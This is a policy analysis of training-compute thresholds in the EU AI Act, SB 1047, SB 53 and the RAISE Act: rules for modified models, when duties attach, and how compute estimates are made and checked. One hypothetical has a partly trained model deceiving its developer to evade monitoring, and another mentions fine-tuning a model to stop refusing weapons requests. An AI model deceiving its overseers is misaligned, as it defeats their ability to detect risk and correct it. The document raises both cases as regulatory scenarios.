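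The one-third threshold treats models of different sizes equally, but not models trained on different amounts of data. For an ordinary language model, using a third of the original training compute means training on a third as many tokens. Among the Commission's example models, the threshold is 1.1 trillion tokens for the one with 3.8 billion parameters but 12 trillion for the one with 600 million, which was originally trained on far more data.

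If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties are limited. It must document its modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it used for that modification. A new provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the full set of systemic-risk duties. According to the Commission, this is because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

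The Commission expected few companies to reach the threshold at first and called the rule "primarily forward-looking". At least one company now appears to be well past it. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), a Cursor employee put the base model's share of the pre-training at roughly a quarter. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that the next version, Composer 2.5, uses the same base. Cursor attributes 85% of that version's compute to additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% is the base model's training, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot did, well above the one-third threshold. Cursor could still argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose.

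Cursor named the base model only after Moonshot's staff had examined Composer 2. Regulators can't apply a relative rule to a model if they don't know it is a modified version of another.

The rule also leaves a gap for modifications just below its cutoff. Suppose one company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the threshold for systemic risk. But the modification used only 31% as much compute as the original training, so the modifier isn't a provider, and the original provider doesn't have to count training that someone else did. If the modifier had used 3 × 10^24, it would have become a provider, and the Commission's rule on reused parameters would have added the base model's compute to its total. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could close the gap by treating it that way. *Defining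 AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues more broadly that, because the EU AI Act doesn't clearly define a model, it is unclear whether some modified models are regulated at all.

Successive modifications raise a similar problem. If one company adds 30% to a model's training compute and another adds 30% to the result, the final model has 69% more compute than the first, even though each company added less than a third of the compute in the model it received. The guidelines don't specify whether "the original model" means the first in the chain or the one the latest modifier received.

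### When the modifier doesn't know the original figure

A modifier may have no way to calculate a third of the original compute. If it can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant EU threshold:

- **Original model with systemic risk:** a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- **Other general-purpose models:** a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP

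In effect, the Commission assumes that the original is as small as a typical model in its class can be. This can make the rule far stricter for a modifier that doesn't know the original's training compute. For the base model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier that knows the figure can use up to 2 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider. A modifier that doesn't know it can use only a sixtieth of that, so fine-tuning with 1% of the base model's compute would make it a provider.

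The original provider has to include its computational resources in the technical documentation it keeps for the AI Office. Companies building on the model get separate documentation, which the European Commission describes as covering the model's intended tasks, technical specifications and training data, without mentioning compute. The provider can therefore withhold the compute figure that many of its customers could use to show they are exempt.

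The fallback should still be rare for open models. Anyone who downloads the parameters can count them, and if the developer has published the number of training tokens, the standard formula gives an estimate of the training compute. The fallback matters mainly when the developer keeps the token count secret, or licenses its parameters privately and discloses little else.

### SB 1047's fixed amount

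The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), vetoed that September, would have made anyone who fine-tuned a covered model the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and that compute cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices. The new developer would have had the full set of duties.

A fixed amount is easier to apply because the modifier only needs to know whether the original model is covered, not how much compute went into it. For a base model trained with just over 10^26 operations, it also sets nearly the same threshold as the EU's rule, since 3 × 10^25 is about 30% of the base model's compute. The two thresholds diverge as base models grow. With a base of 10^27 operations, SB 1047 would have made a company a developer for adding 3% more compute, while the EU's threshold would be more than ten times higher.

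Falling compute prices would have narrowed both this rule and the bill's main $100 million test. By Heim and Koessler's figures, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million in 2024 and would have cost less than $10 million by about late 2026. The $10 million condition would then have been harder to meet than the compute condition.

For smaller changes, SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible for "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software and copies changed in ways other than fine-tuning. Before training, the developer would have needed a safety protocol covering both the model and its derivatives. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including derivatives made by people with no connection to it. Its duty to be able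 to shut models down would have covered only copies it controlled.

In the version of the bill described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis, a separate clause counted any copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative. When legislators later added the $10 million condition for new covered models, they added it to this clause too. The final wording was odd because, read literally, it made a copy fine-tuned for $1 million neither a new covered model nor a derivative.

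This was probably a drafting mistake, because cheap fine-tuning is an obvious way to remove a model's safeguards. The damage would have been limited, because the developer still had to test for the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning at any cost.

### Whose compute counts in California and New York?

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act impose their duties on frontier developers, but two clauses make it unclear whether someone who modifies another developer's model is one. Both clauses appear in AGORA's copy of SB 53 and in the New York State Senate's text of the amended act. The first counts compute from the original training run behind a frontier model and from any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The second makes someone a frontier developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute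 to meet the threshold.

On one reading, the original developer's compute counts toward the modifier's total. The first clause doesn't require the "preceding" model to be the developer's own, and it expressly includes the original training run. The second clause refers to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, which contain that rule for counting compute. On this reading, a company that briefly fine-tunes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer.

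The other reading counts only the compute the modifier used, because the second clause refers to what "the person" has used. If somebody else's compute were enough, this condition would add very little. Every finished frontier model, by definition, took more than 10^26 operations to train, so anyone who trained one would meet the condition automatically. The condition would still matter for unfinished models, where a developer only "intends" to reach the threshold, but legislators could have covered those without specifying whose compute it was.

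Little has been written on this question. *More on SB 53*, a blog post that criticized the bill before it passed, reads "the person" as "(not someone else)" and concludes that companies fine-tuning another developer's model have no obligations. A reader replied that the first clause seems to require the opposite, and asked why the original training run wouldn't count. Two professional summaries leave the question open. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the total in both laws as cumulative, including fine-tuning and modifications, without specifying whose. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, paraphrases the first clause without the words "the developer applies".

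Counting only the modifier's own compute is the better reading because it gives effect to every word of the second clause and avoids a result that California's legislature probably did not want. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospitals and retailers. If the original compute counted, any of them that fine-tuned an open frontier model could become a large frontier developer and have to publish a safety framework. University laboratories could become frontier developers too, although New York exempts academic research at accredited institutions in the state.

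The drawback is that a frontier model can then exist without a frontier developer. Two companies that divide the training may each stay below the threshold, whereas a single company would have to count all of it. This could happen even within one corporate group, since both laws add up the revenue of affiliates but not their compute. New York's act partly addresses this by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so a regulator could treat two cooperating companies as one. SB 53 doesn't define "person", although SB 1047 had used the same phrase as New York's act.

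*More on SB 53* warned that the duty to publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model might require the original developer to report on changes made by outsiders, and recommended adding a sentence to exclude them. Legislators didn't add one, but the worry seems exaggerated, because the duty arises from deploying the modified version, which the original developer doesn't do. However, if a company that is already a frontier developer because of its own models releases a substantially modified version of a rival's frontier model, the wording appears to require a report.

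### Three modified models

The table shows how each rule applies to a company that modifies someone else's language model and hasn't trained a frontier model of its own. "Yes" means the company itself takes on duties.

| Base model and added compute | EU AI Act (in force), under the Commission's guidelines | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in effect) and amended RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027), own compute only | The same two laws, adding the base model's compute |
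|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25, plus 2 × 10^25 | No: 22% of the base | No: the base isn't covered | No: 2 × 10^25 | Yes: 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 3 × 10^26, plus 4 × 10^25 | No: 13% of the base | Yes: above both 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | No: 4 × 10^25 | Yes: 3.4 × 10^26 |
| Unknown but above 10^25, plus 4 × 10^24 | Yes: above the fallback of 3.3 × 10^24 | No: below 3 × 10^25 | No: 4 × 10^24 | Only if the base took more than 9.6 × 10^25 |

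In the first case, one company pre-trains the frontier model from the earlier example and another fine-tunes it. Neither company has duties in California or New York if only its own compute counts. In the EU, the original provider has systemic-risk duties for the base model, and the modifier has none.

SB 1047 would have covered only the second modifier. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the base model and the fine-tuning were both well above the bill's cost thresholds. The same fine-tuning would have to be two and a half times as large to reach the EU's threshold, which is 10^26 for this base model.

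The third modifier adds the least compute, a tenth as much as the second, yet it is the only one the EU covers. It is covered only because it doesn't know how much compute the base model took. If it learned that the base took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would rise to about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier would no longer be covered. Learning the true figure would free it from full systemic-risk duties for any base of at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Like any provider, it could also contest the classification.

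### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

None of these rules measures whether the modified model behaves differently from the original. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring that directly. It is one of six external studies in the Joint Research Centre collection that also includes Erben and colleagues' work on compute. The centre's pool of experts also advised the Commission on its guidelines.

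The method they prefer starts by testing both models on tasks of varying difficulty and giving each a level in four broad areas of ability. The distance between the models is the sum of the differences:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

The original model's levels are a₁ to a₄, and the modified model's are b₁ to b₄. If the original has levels of 4, 3, 5 and 2 and the modified version has 5, 3, 5 and 4, the distance is 1 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 3. The modified version would count as a new model if the distance exceeded a chosen threshold. The study uses a sum rather than the largest single difference because successive changes in the same direction add up. If one company raised the first level and another then raised the fourth, their distances of 1 and 2 would also total 3. This would help with chains of modifications that the one-third rule handles badly.

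An alternative is to compare the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Its measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. A score of 1 means that the models always give the same answer with full confidence, and 0 means that they agree no more than unrelated models would. With observed agreement of 0.85 and expected agreement of 0.70, κ is 0.5.

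The two measures can give conflicting results. A modified model may get different questions right while keeping the same overall levels, so only its answers appear to have changed. It may also answer easy questions as before but become much better at hard ones, which raises its levels but changes few answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the levels because breadth of ability makes a model general-purpose, and because a comparison of answers depends heavily on which questions the tester picks.

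A behavioural test doesn't require knowing the original model's training compute, so the third modifier in the table could use one if it could run the original. The test also works for changes that training compute can't measure, such as quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Quantisation takes no training but can make the model worse.

But the test isn't ready to serve as a legal rule. The study sets no threshold for either measure. It describes this as a policy choice and has no data on how many models each threshold would cover. Testing every modified model would also be a burden, and modifiers would learn the result only after training. The study therefore suggests experiments to find out whether indicators that are easier to measure, such as compute or the amount of data, predict changes in behaviour. Researchers would modify several models with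 the same method at different strengths and measure the distance each time.

The one-third rule is an indicator of this kind. The Commission bases it on an "expectation" that the modified model will be significantly different, and cites no such experiments. The study gives reasons to doubt that any single fraction would fit every method. Some kinds of fine-tuning need far less compute than others to change a model, and removing a skill takes much less training than adding one.

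Measuring ability alone would also miss some dangerous changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's risk and its propensities (what it tends to do) may change while its abilities stay the same, but they leave a test of propensities to future work. A model trained to stop refusing requests for help with weapons, for example, might have the same ability levels as before. The compute rules would usually miss this modification too, because it needs so little training.

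In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a 2025 law journal article, Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test for such cases. They would keep a compute threshold but add a check on whether the modification introduces a new risk or amplifies an existing one. They also recommend keeping a copy of the base model, so that investigators can run the same request on both versions and see which company's training caused a harmful answer. A check on risk requires more judgement than a compute threshold does, and companies making small changes would find it harder to be sure they are exempt.

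## Do duties attach to planned compute or to compute already used?

A law can attach duties at four moments: when a developer commits resources to a training run, when it starts the run, when the compute used crosses the threshold, and when it releases the model. Suppose a developer plans a run at 1.2 times the threshold, lasting 100 days at a steady pace. It might reserve the chips two weeks before the start, and would cross the threshold on about day 83, finish on day 100 and release the model some weeks later. Before day 83, a regulator can tell that the run will cross the threshold only from the developer's plan.

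| Text | Committing resources | Starting the run | Crossing the threshold | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reports to the government begin | Reports continue | Reports continue | Reports continue |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No duty | Before the start: cybersecurity, shutdown capability, safety protocol | No new duty | Before release or ordinary internal use: risk assessment and safeguards |
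| EU AI Act (in force) | Notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold | Before the start: estimate of the total. Afterwards: monitoring | Systemic-risk duties begin | Systemic-risk duties continue |
| SB 53 (in effect) | No duty | Safety framework, for large developers | No new duty | Transparency report |
| Amended RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | No duty | Safety framework and registration, for large developers | No new duty | Transparency report |

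The original RAISE Act, since replaced, based duties on compute already used, so a company had no duties while training its first frontier model.

### Notice and duties in the EU

Article 52(1) of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The July 2026 consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, marks no change to this wording.

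Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider should estimate a model's cumulative compute before it starts pre-training. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider should notify the Commission. If not, it should keep tracking the model's actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's lifecycle, and notify the Commission if the forecast rises above the threshold. The provider may have to give notice before it is certain that the model will cross the threshold, once it can foresee that this is "reasonably likely".

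The other systemic-risk duties, such as evaluating the model and protecting it from theft, begin later. They apply once the model belongs to the systemic-risk class, and the compute presumption applies only once the total has passed 10^25, which is day 83 in the 100-day example. A run planned at k times the threshold crosses it after using 1/k of its compute, so the duties begin latest in runs that only just exceed the threshold. The crossing comes 83% of the way through a run planned at 1.2 times the threshold, halfway through at twice and 10% of the way through at ten times.

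Another passage in the guidelines suggests that the duties start earlier, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, which begins with pre-training. The more specific rule on when the duties begin probably prevails, but a provider that expects to cross the threshold on day 83 still has to prepare before then.

A provider can't postpone its duties by failing to notify the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold. The duties apply from the moment the model qualified, and the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. If the Commission designates a model below the threshold, the duties begin only when it informs the provider.

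The act's definitions are hard to reconcile with notice before training. A provider is someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. Under a literal reading, a company halfway through pre-training isn't yet a provider. But that reading would leave the words "will be met" with little purpose, and according to recital 112, providers should know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. A company with no plan to offer its model in the EU has a better argument that it doesn't have to notify anyone.

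### When can a developer know?

Erben and colleagues divide development into six stages, with the developer knowing more about the final compute total at each stage. Their timings are approximate because AI companies rarely describe their planning in public.

| Stage | Typical timing | Drawback of giving notice then |
|---|---|---|
| Planning infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | The compute estimate is very uncertain |
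| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | The estimate is still substantially uncertain |
| Scaling experiments (small runs that help predict the large one) | 2–6 weeks before | The developer may still change its methods |
| Committing resources to pre-training | Days to 2 weeks before | Regulators have little time to prepare |
| Starting training | Day 0 | The developer has already committed significant resources |
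| Finishing training | Usually 2–6 months later | It is too late for preventive measures |

They propose giving notice at the fourth stage, when the developer has settled on a design and committed the chips but hasn't yet used most of the compute. This is close to what the Commission's guidelines require.

The study is inconsistent about how early this would be. Its table puts the commitment a few days to two weeks before training, but its summary puts the final compute decisions three to four weeks before. The provider has up to two weeks after the commitment to notify the Commission, so the difference can determine whether notice arrives before training starts. If the provider commits resources five days before the start and uses the full two weeks, the notice arrives on day nine of the run. If it commits them four weeks before, the notice arrives at least two weeks before training starts.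 Article 52 also requires notice "without delay", but that doesn't guarantee notice before training starts.

Even the later notice could be useful. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator that needed four weeks to prepare an evaluation should receive notice at least four weeks before the model is complete. A notice on day nine of a 60-day run would leave more than seven weeks.

An early notice is limited mainly because there is no model to test yet, so a provider that contests its classification at this stage can offer only forecasts and comparisons with existing models. The study therefore recommends a short notice when the provider allocates compute, a more detailed submission when training ends, and another once the model is final. The guidelines' notification rules set out only the first.

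Continuous training is harder to fit into this scheme because a company that keeps updating a model may never make a single large commitment. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notice when the company commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. They also warn that large-scale post-training can leave less time for notice, because the developer already has a design and may need fewer experiments. They ask regulators to define "reasonable certainty" about crossing the threshold. The Commission's "reasonably likely" standard is only a partial answer because it doesn't specify how likely crossing must be.

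### Intent in the American texts

Executive Order 14110's reporting duty could apply the earliest, before development began. It covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, as quoted in Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). "Demonstrating" suggests outward evidence, such as a chip order or a public announcement, but the order didn't specify what evidence was enough.

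The Commerce Department's proposed rule replaced this open-ended phrase with a time limit. According to Mayer Brown (2024), the rule also covered runs that a company planned to conduct within six months. Arnold & Porter's *Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the reporting dates as the 15th of January, April, July and October. A company that had planned a 1 October run by 15 April would have reported it five and a half months ahead. But a company that decided on 16 April to start a run on 1 May would not have had to report it until 15 July, 75 days after the start, when a two-month run would already have finished.

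In AGORA's copy of the bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions, rather than give early notice, before "beginning to initially train a covered model". The bill defined a covered model as one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, but no model meets that definition before training begins. The duty therefore made sense only if coverage depended on how much compute the developer planned to use.

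The bill also required the operator of a computing cluster to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model when the customer used enough compute to train one. The operator had to record the customer's identity and business purpose, and repeat the check before each later use on that scale.

SB 53 replaced these pre-training requirements with duties at deployment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is accurate for smaller developers, whose main duty is to publish a transparency report at release. But large developers' safety frameworks must also cover the security of unreleased parameters and the risks of using a model internally, so they have some duties even for models they never release.

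### "Intends to use" and "was trained"

Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a frontier developer is someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. Reserving chips isn't enough, because training must have started. But both laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations. On day 40 of the example run, the developer has used only 4.8 × 10^25 operations, so no model meets that definition yet.

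On a literal reading, the company becomes a frontier developer only on day 83, when its total passes 10^26. This makes "intends to use" redundant, since by then the company has already used enough compute. The better reading is that "frontier model" includes an unfinished model that will exceed the threshold if training goes to plan. SB 53 offers some support for this reading, because the yearly review of its definitions must aim to let developers know as early as possible whether the law covers them.

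The choice of reading matters most if something goes wrong during training. Suppose that on day 40 the unfinished model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Both laws count this as a critical safety incident only if the model is a frontier model. The developer must therefore report it to the state under the better reading, but not under the literal one.

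A developer could also argue for a compromise in which it becomes a frontier developer on day 0 but its model becomes a frontier model only on day 83. Legislators included the words about intent in the definition of a frontier developer but not in the definition of a frontier model. But the developer definition refers to starting to train "a frontier model", so this reading would give that term two meanings. Adding "or that its developer is training with the intention of exceeding" the threshold to the model definition would resolve the ambiguity.

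New York also requires a large frontier developer to have a current disclosure statement before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, according to the New York State Senate's text. A company with revenue above $500 million should therefore file one before starting its first frontier run there. The penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, or $100,000 over the 100-day run, plus unpaid fees and any other penalties.

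### A stopped run and a late crossing

Two cases show how much a developer's duties depend on its plan. In the first, a developer plans a run at 1.2 times the threshold but stops after using 0.72 times the threshold. In the second, it plans a run at 0.9 times the threshold and later decides on further training that brings the total to 1.05 times.

The hypothetical developer in the table has revenue above $500 million and no other model above the threshold. The SB 1047 entries also use a cost of $100 million for 10^26 operations, so that a model passes the compute and cost tests together. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, even the full planned run would have cost $84 million, so the bill wouldn't have covered the model.

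| Text | Planned at 1.2, stopped at 0.72 | Planned at 0.9, later reaches 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reports on the plan, then on the change | Reports once the company plans the extra training, if post-training counts |
| Commerce Department's proposed rule (never took effect) | Notice of the planned run, then an update | No notice, because each run is below the threshold |
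| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Precautions before training; no duties at release | No precautions before training; risk assessment before release, if post-training counts |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Notice based on the plan; systemic-risk duties never begin | Notice within two weeks of planning the extra training; systemic-risk duties at the crossing |
| SB 53 (in effect) and amended RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large-developer duties until the company abandons the plan; no transparency report | Large-developer duties once it decides on the extra training; transparency report at the new version's release |

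In the EU, the provider of the stopped run has notified the Commission about a model that never crossed the threshold. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines' notification rules include a procedure for withdrawing the notice, though the provider could write to the Commission. If the provider later resumes training from the saved parameters, additional compute equal to 0.28 times the threshold would bring the model to the threshold.

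The Commerce Department's proposal addressed changes of plan more explicitly. Companies would have reported changes every quarter after their first notice, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* also describes quarterly statements confirming that a company had nothing to report.

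In California and New York, the present tense of "intends" suggests that the developer loses its status when it gives up the plan. It could still be liable for any rule it broke during the run. Under SB 1047, a developer that had started training without a shutdown capability could have argued that it broke no rule because no covered model ever existed. The Attorney General would have answered that a duty to act before training can't depend on how training ends.

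Crossing the threshold late is a surprise only if the developer hadn't planned the extra training. The EU estimate is cumulative, so a provider that plans from the start to use 0.9 times the threshold for pre-training and 0.15 times for post-training has a planned total of 1.05 times the threshold and should notify the Commission before pre-training. The same total should count as what a developer "intends to use" in California and New York, although neither law requires a written estimate.

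If the developer did change its mind, SB 1047 would have worked poorly, because its deadline for precautions fell before initial training and it set no later one. The EU's monitoring duty works better, because a new post-training budget changes the expected total and triggers a notice. But if the model is already on the market, the provider's systemic-risk duties begin while the public is using it. And if the extra training takes only ten days, the model could cross the threshold before the two-week limit for giving notice runs out.

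### Plans or records?

A developer's plan for a large pre-training run is easier to prove than most intentions, because the developer has to reserve chips, approve a budget and run experiments. If it contracts for 100 days of computing, for example, it can't easily claim that it planned only a 70-day run. Plans for post-training are harder to prove, because a developer can extend post-training a little at a time on chips it already has.

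Plans are also easy to revise, and some are conditional from the start. Suppose a developer plans to review its results at 0.8 times the threshold, then either stop or continue to 1.3 times. The EU's test can handle this case because the provider has to judge whether crossing the threshold is reasonably likely. A test based on what the developer "intends to use" is harder to apply, because the developer could say that it intends only to reach the review, and a prosecutor would have to show that the decision to continue was a formality.

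Compute already used is a recorded fact, and a good argument for delaying duties until the total crosses the threshold is that a partly trained model at 0.8 times the threshold isn't obviously more dangerous than a finished model at the same level, which the compute trigger doesn't cover. But a developer can't build strong security or a reliable shutdown procedure in a day. If it starts considering them only when a 100-day run crosses the threshold on day 83, it has 17 days before training ends, and someone may already have stolen a nearly complete copy of the model.

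The two kinds of mistake also differ in severity. An unnecessary notice about a run that stops early means some extra paperwork for the developer, while a missing precaution may be impossible to make up for after a theft. This favours using planned compute for notice and preparation, and compute already used for the final classification of the model. The EU comes closest to this, but its rules would be stronger if basic security duties began when the run starts instead of when it crosses the compute threshold. California requires no notice of a planned run, so unless the developer has an incident or a risk assessment of internal use to report, the state may first learn of a new frontier model on the day of its release.

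## Who works out the number, and can anyone check it?

Under each of these laws, the developer makes the first estimate of its own training compute. The laws differ in how much they prescribe about that estimate.

| Text | Rules for the estimate |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | None |
| Commerce Department's proposed rule (never took effect) | A combined multiply-and-add counts as two operations |
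| SB 1047 (vetoed) and the RAISE Act as signed (replaced) | None for operations; average cloud prices for the cost |
| EU AI Act (in force), under the Commission's guidelines | Any method accurate within 30%; all precisions count equally; notifications give two significant figures and describe the method |
| SB 53 (in effect) and the amended RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | None |

The California and New York acts provide no formula, reporting format or margin of error, so whether a model is covered depends on the true total. A developer that honestly estimates 9.5 × 10^25 operations when the real figure is 1.05 × 10^26 has made a frontier model without knowing it.

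### What a 30% margin allows

The European Commission accepts any method whose result is, "in the providers' best judgement", accurate within 30% of the reported figure. It allows this margin because compute is hard to estimate precisely, especially before training ends. A provider that notifies the Commission gives the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains its method and approximations. Every provider that makes an estimate should also document its assumptions and the uncertainty.

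Suppose a provider estimates 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, and the top of that range is above the threshold. The same uncertainty affects every estimate between

10^25 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25

because the true total could then be on either side of 10^25.

A provider whose best estimate is 1.15 × 10^25 probably can't report 9.0 × 10^24, although a literal reading of the margin might allow it because the two figures are within 30% of each other. The margin allows for imprecision, but a provider that believes its total is 1.15 × 10^25 knows that it has met the threshold. Guidelines also can't change a threshold set in the act.

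If a provider honestly estimates 9.0 × 10^24, and the 30% error margin represents two standard deviations of a normal distribution, there is about a 23% chance that the true total exceeds 10^25. If the provider decides that this doesn't make crossing the threshold "reasonably likely", it sends no notification, and the Commission won't see the estimate unless it asks.

### Numerical precision

According to Erben and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 can perform close to 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit formats typically double the speed. Because the European Commission counts operations equally at any precision, a provider that estimates from hardware has to use the peak speed for the format it trained in. For 10,000 chips running for 25 days at 40% utilisation, the totals are:

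- **16-bit:** 10^4 × (2.16 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP
- **8-bit:** 10^4 × (2.16 × 10^6) × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

A provider that trained in 8-bit but took the 16-bit speed from the chip's data sheet would report half its real total and could wrongly conclude it was below the threshold. For the many runs that mix formats, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the shortest format, which tends to overestimate the total.

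Counting all operations equally ignores large differences in how much energy they use. Erben and colleagues calculate that BitNet, a design that stores parameters in about one bit each, uses 38 times less energy for its arithmetic than a 16-bit model. They therefore sketch a discounted formula that replaces the usual 6 with 0.16. The Commission allows no such discount. Its rule is crude, but the standard formula doesn't account for precision either, so equal counting keeps the two estimation methods consistent.

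### Why two estimates of one model differ

For a dense model with 150 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formula based on the model's design gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer also recorded 6.3 million H100 chip-hours, using the hardware formula still requires a figure for utilisation, which Erben and colleagues put between 20% and 60% for language models.

| Utilisation | Hardware-based estimate |
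|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The developer can measure its hardware utilisation, but an outsider has to guess it, and whether the model appears to cross the threshold depends on that guess. Research cited by Erben and colleagues found that the two methods of estimating compute usually agree, and differ by a factor of two at most, even when some inputs are guesses.

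One of the European Commission's examples suggests that the gap can be wider. The Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a language model with a billion parameters, based on 370,000 H100 hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the other formula, a total that high would mean training on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the highest number for any other model on the Commission's list. Training on that highest number, 36 trillion, would take 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of only 16%. The chips were probably much less busy than the Commission assumed, or the chip-hours included other work.

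The design-based formula has its own errors. It leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the training texts, although including it for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only raises the estimate from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models can lead to a bigger mistake, because they use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those should be counted. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give ten times as much.

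Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation, because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. But it can't separate two kinds of work that share a chip, so they advise against excluding particular techniques from the total. The Commission excluded several anyway, including training reward models and recalculating activations. To leave this work out of its total, a provider has to run it on separate chips where it can, or calculate each stage of training from the model's design.

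### Testing a declared figure

An authority could start by comparing a provider's compute estimates from two different methods. The Commission lets providers choose one method, but Erben and colleagues would require estimates from both and treat a disagreement of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This test would only catch gross misreporting. A provider that used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9.0 × 10^24 would easily pass. A much stricter test would flag honest providers, because their two estimates can differ by a factor of two.

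Agreement between the two estimates can also be misleading. Developers often work out utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by the operations each token should take, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. If they put that utilisation into the hardware formula, they repeat the design-based estimate, so the results will match even if the parameter count is wrong. The comparison is useful only if the utilisation comes from a separate measurement.

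Energy use offers a third estimate. Erben and colleagues explain that the technical documentation providers keep for the AI Office must also include training time and known or estimated energy consumption. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw one kilowatt, 6.3 million chip-hours use 6.3 gigawatt-hours. A provider that declared half as many chip-hours would have to explain the other half of the electricity. But the provider also supplies the energy figure, so false figures would pass this check if they were consistent with each other.

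A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its test results, and investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared total. This needs no confidential information. Unusual performance is a good reason to investigate but proves little by itself, because better training methods or distillation from a larger model could produce the same result as a false declaration.

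Cloud companies' records are better evidence because they don't come from the developer. These companies already record how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected, because they need this for billing. A customer that rented 10,000 connected H100s for 60 days could have performed about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 60% utilisation. That is only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model, since the customer might have trained four models or used the chips half the time to answer users' questions. Erben and colleagues also point out that a developer could split its training between cloud companies, and that the records are weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

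### Finding an undeclared run

Checking declared figures won't catch a training run that the developer never declares. Erben and colleagues suggest making cloud companies identify customers who use large amounts of compute, as banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110 called for a version of this rule for foreign customers, and SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to follow one. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act includes such a rule.

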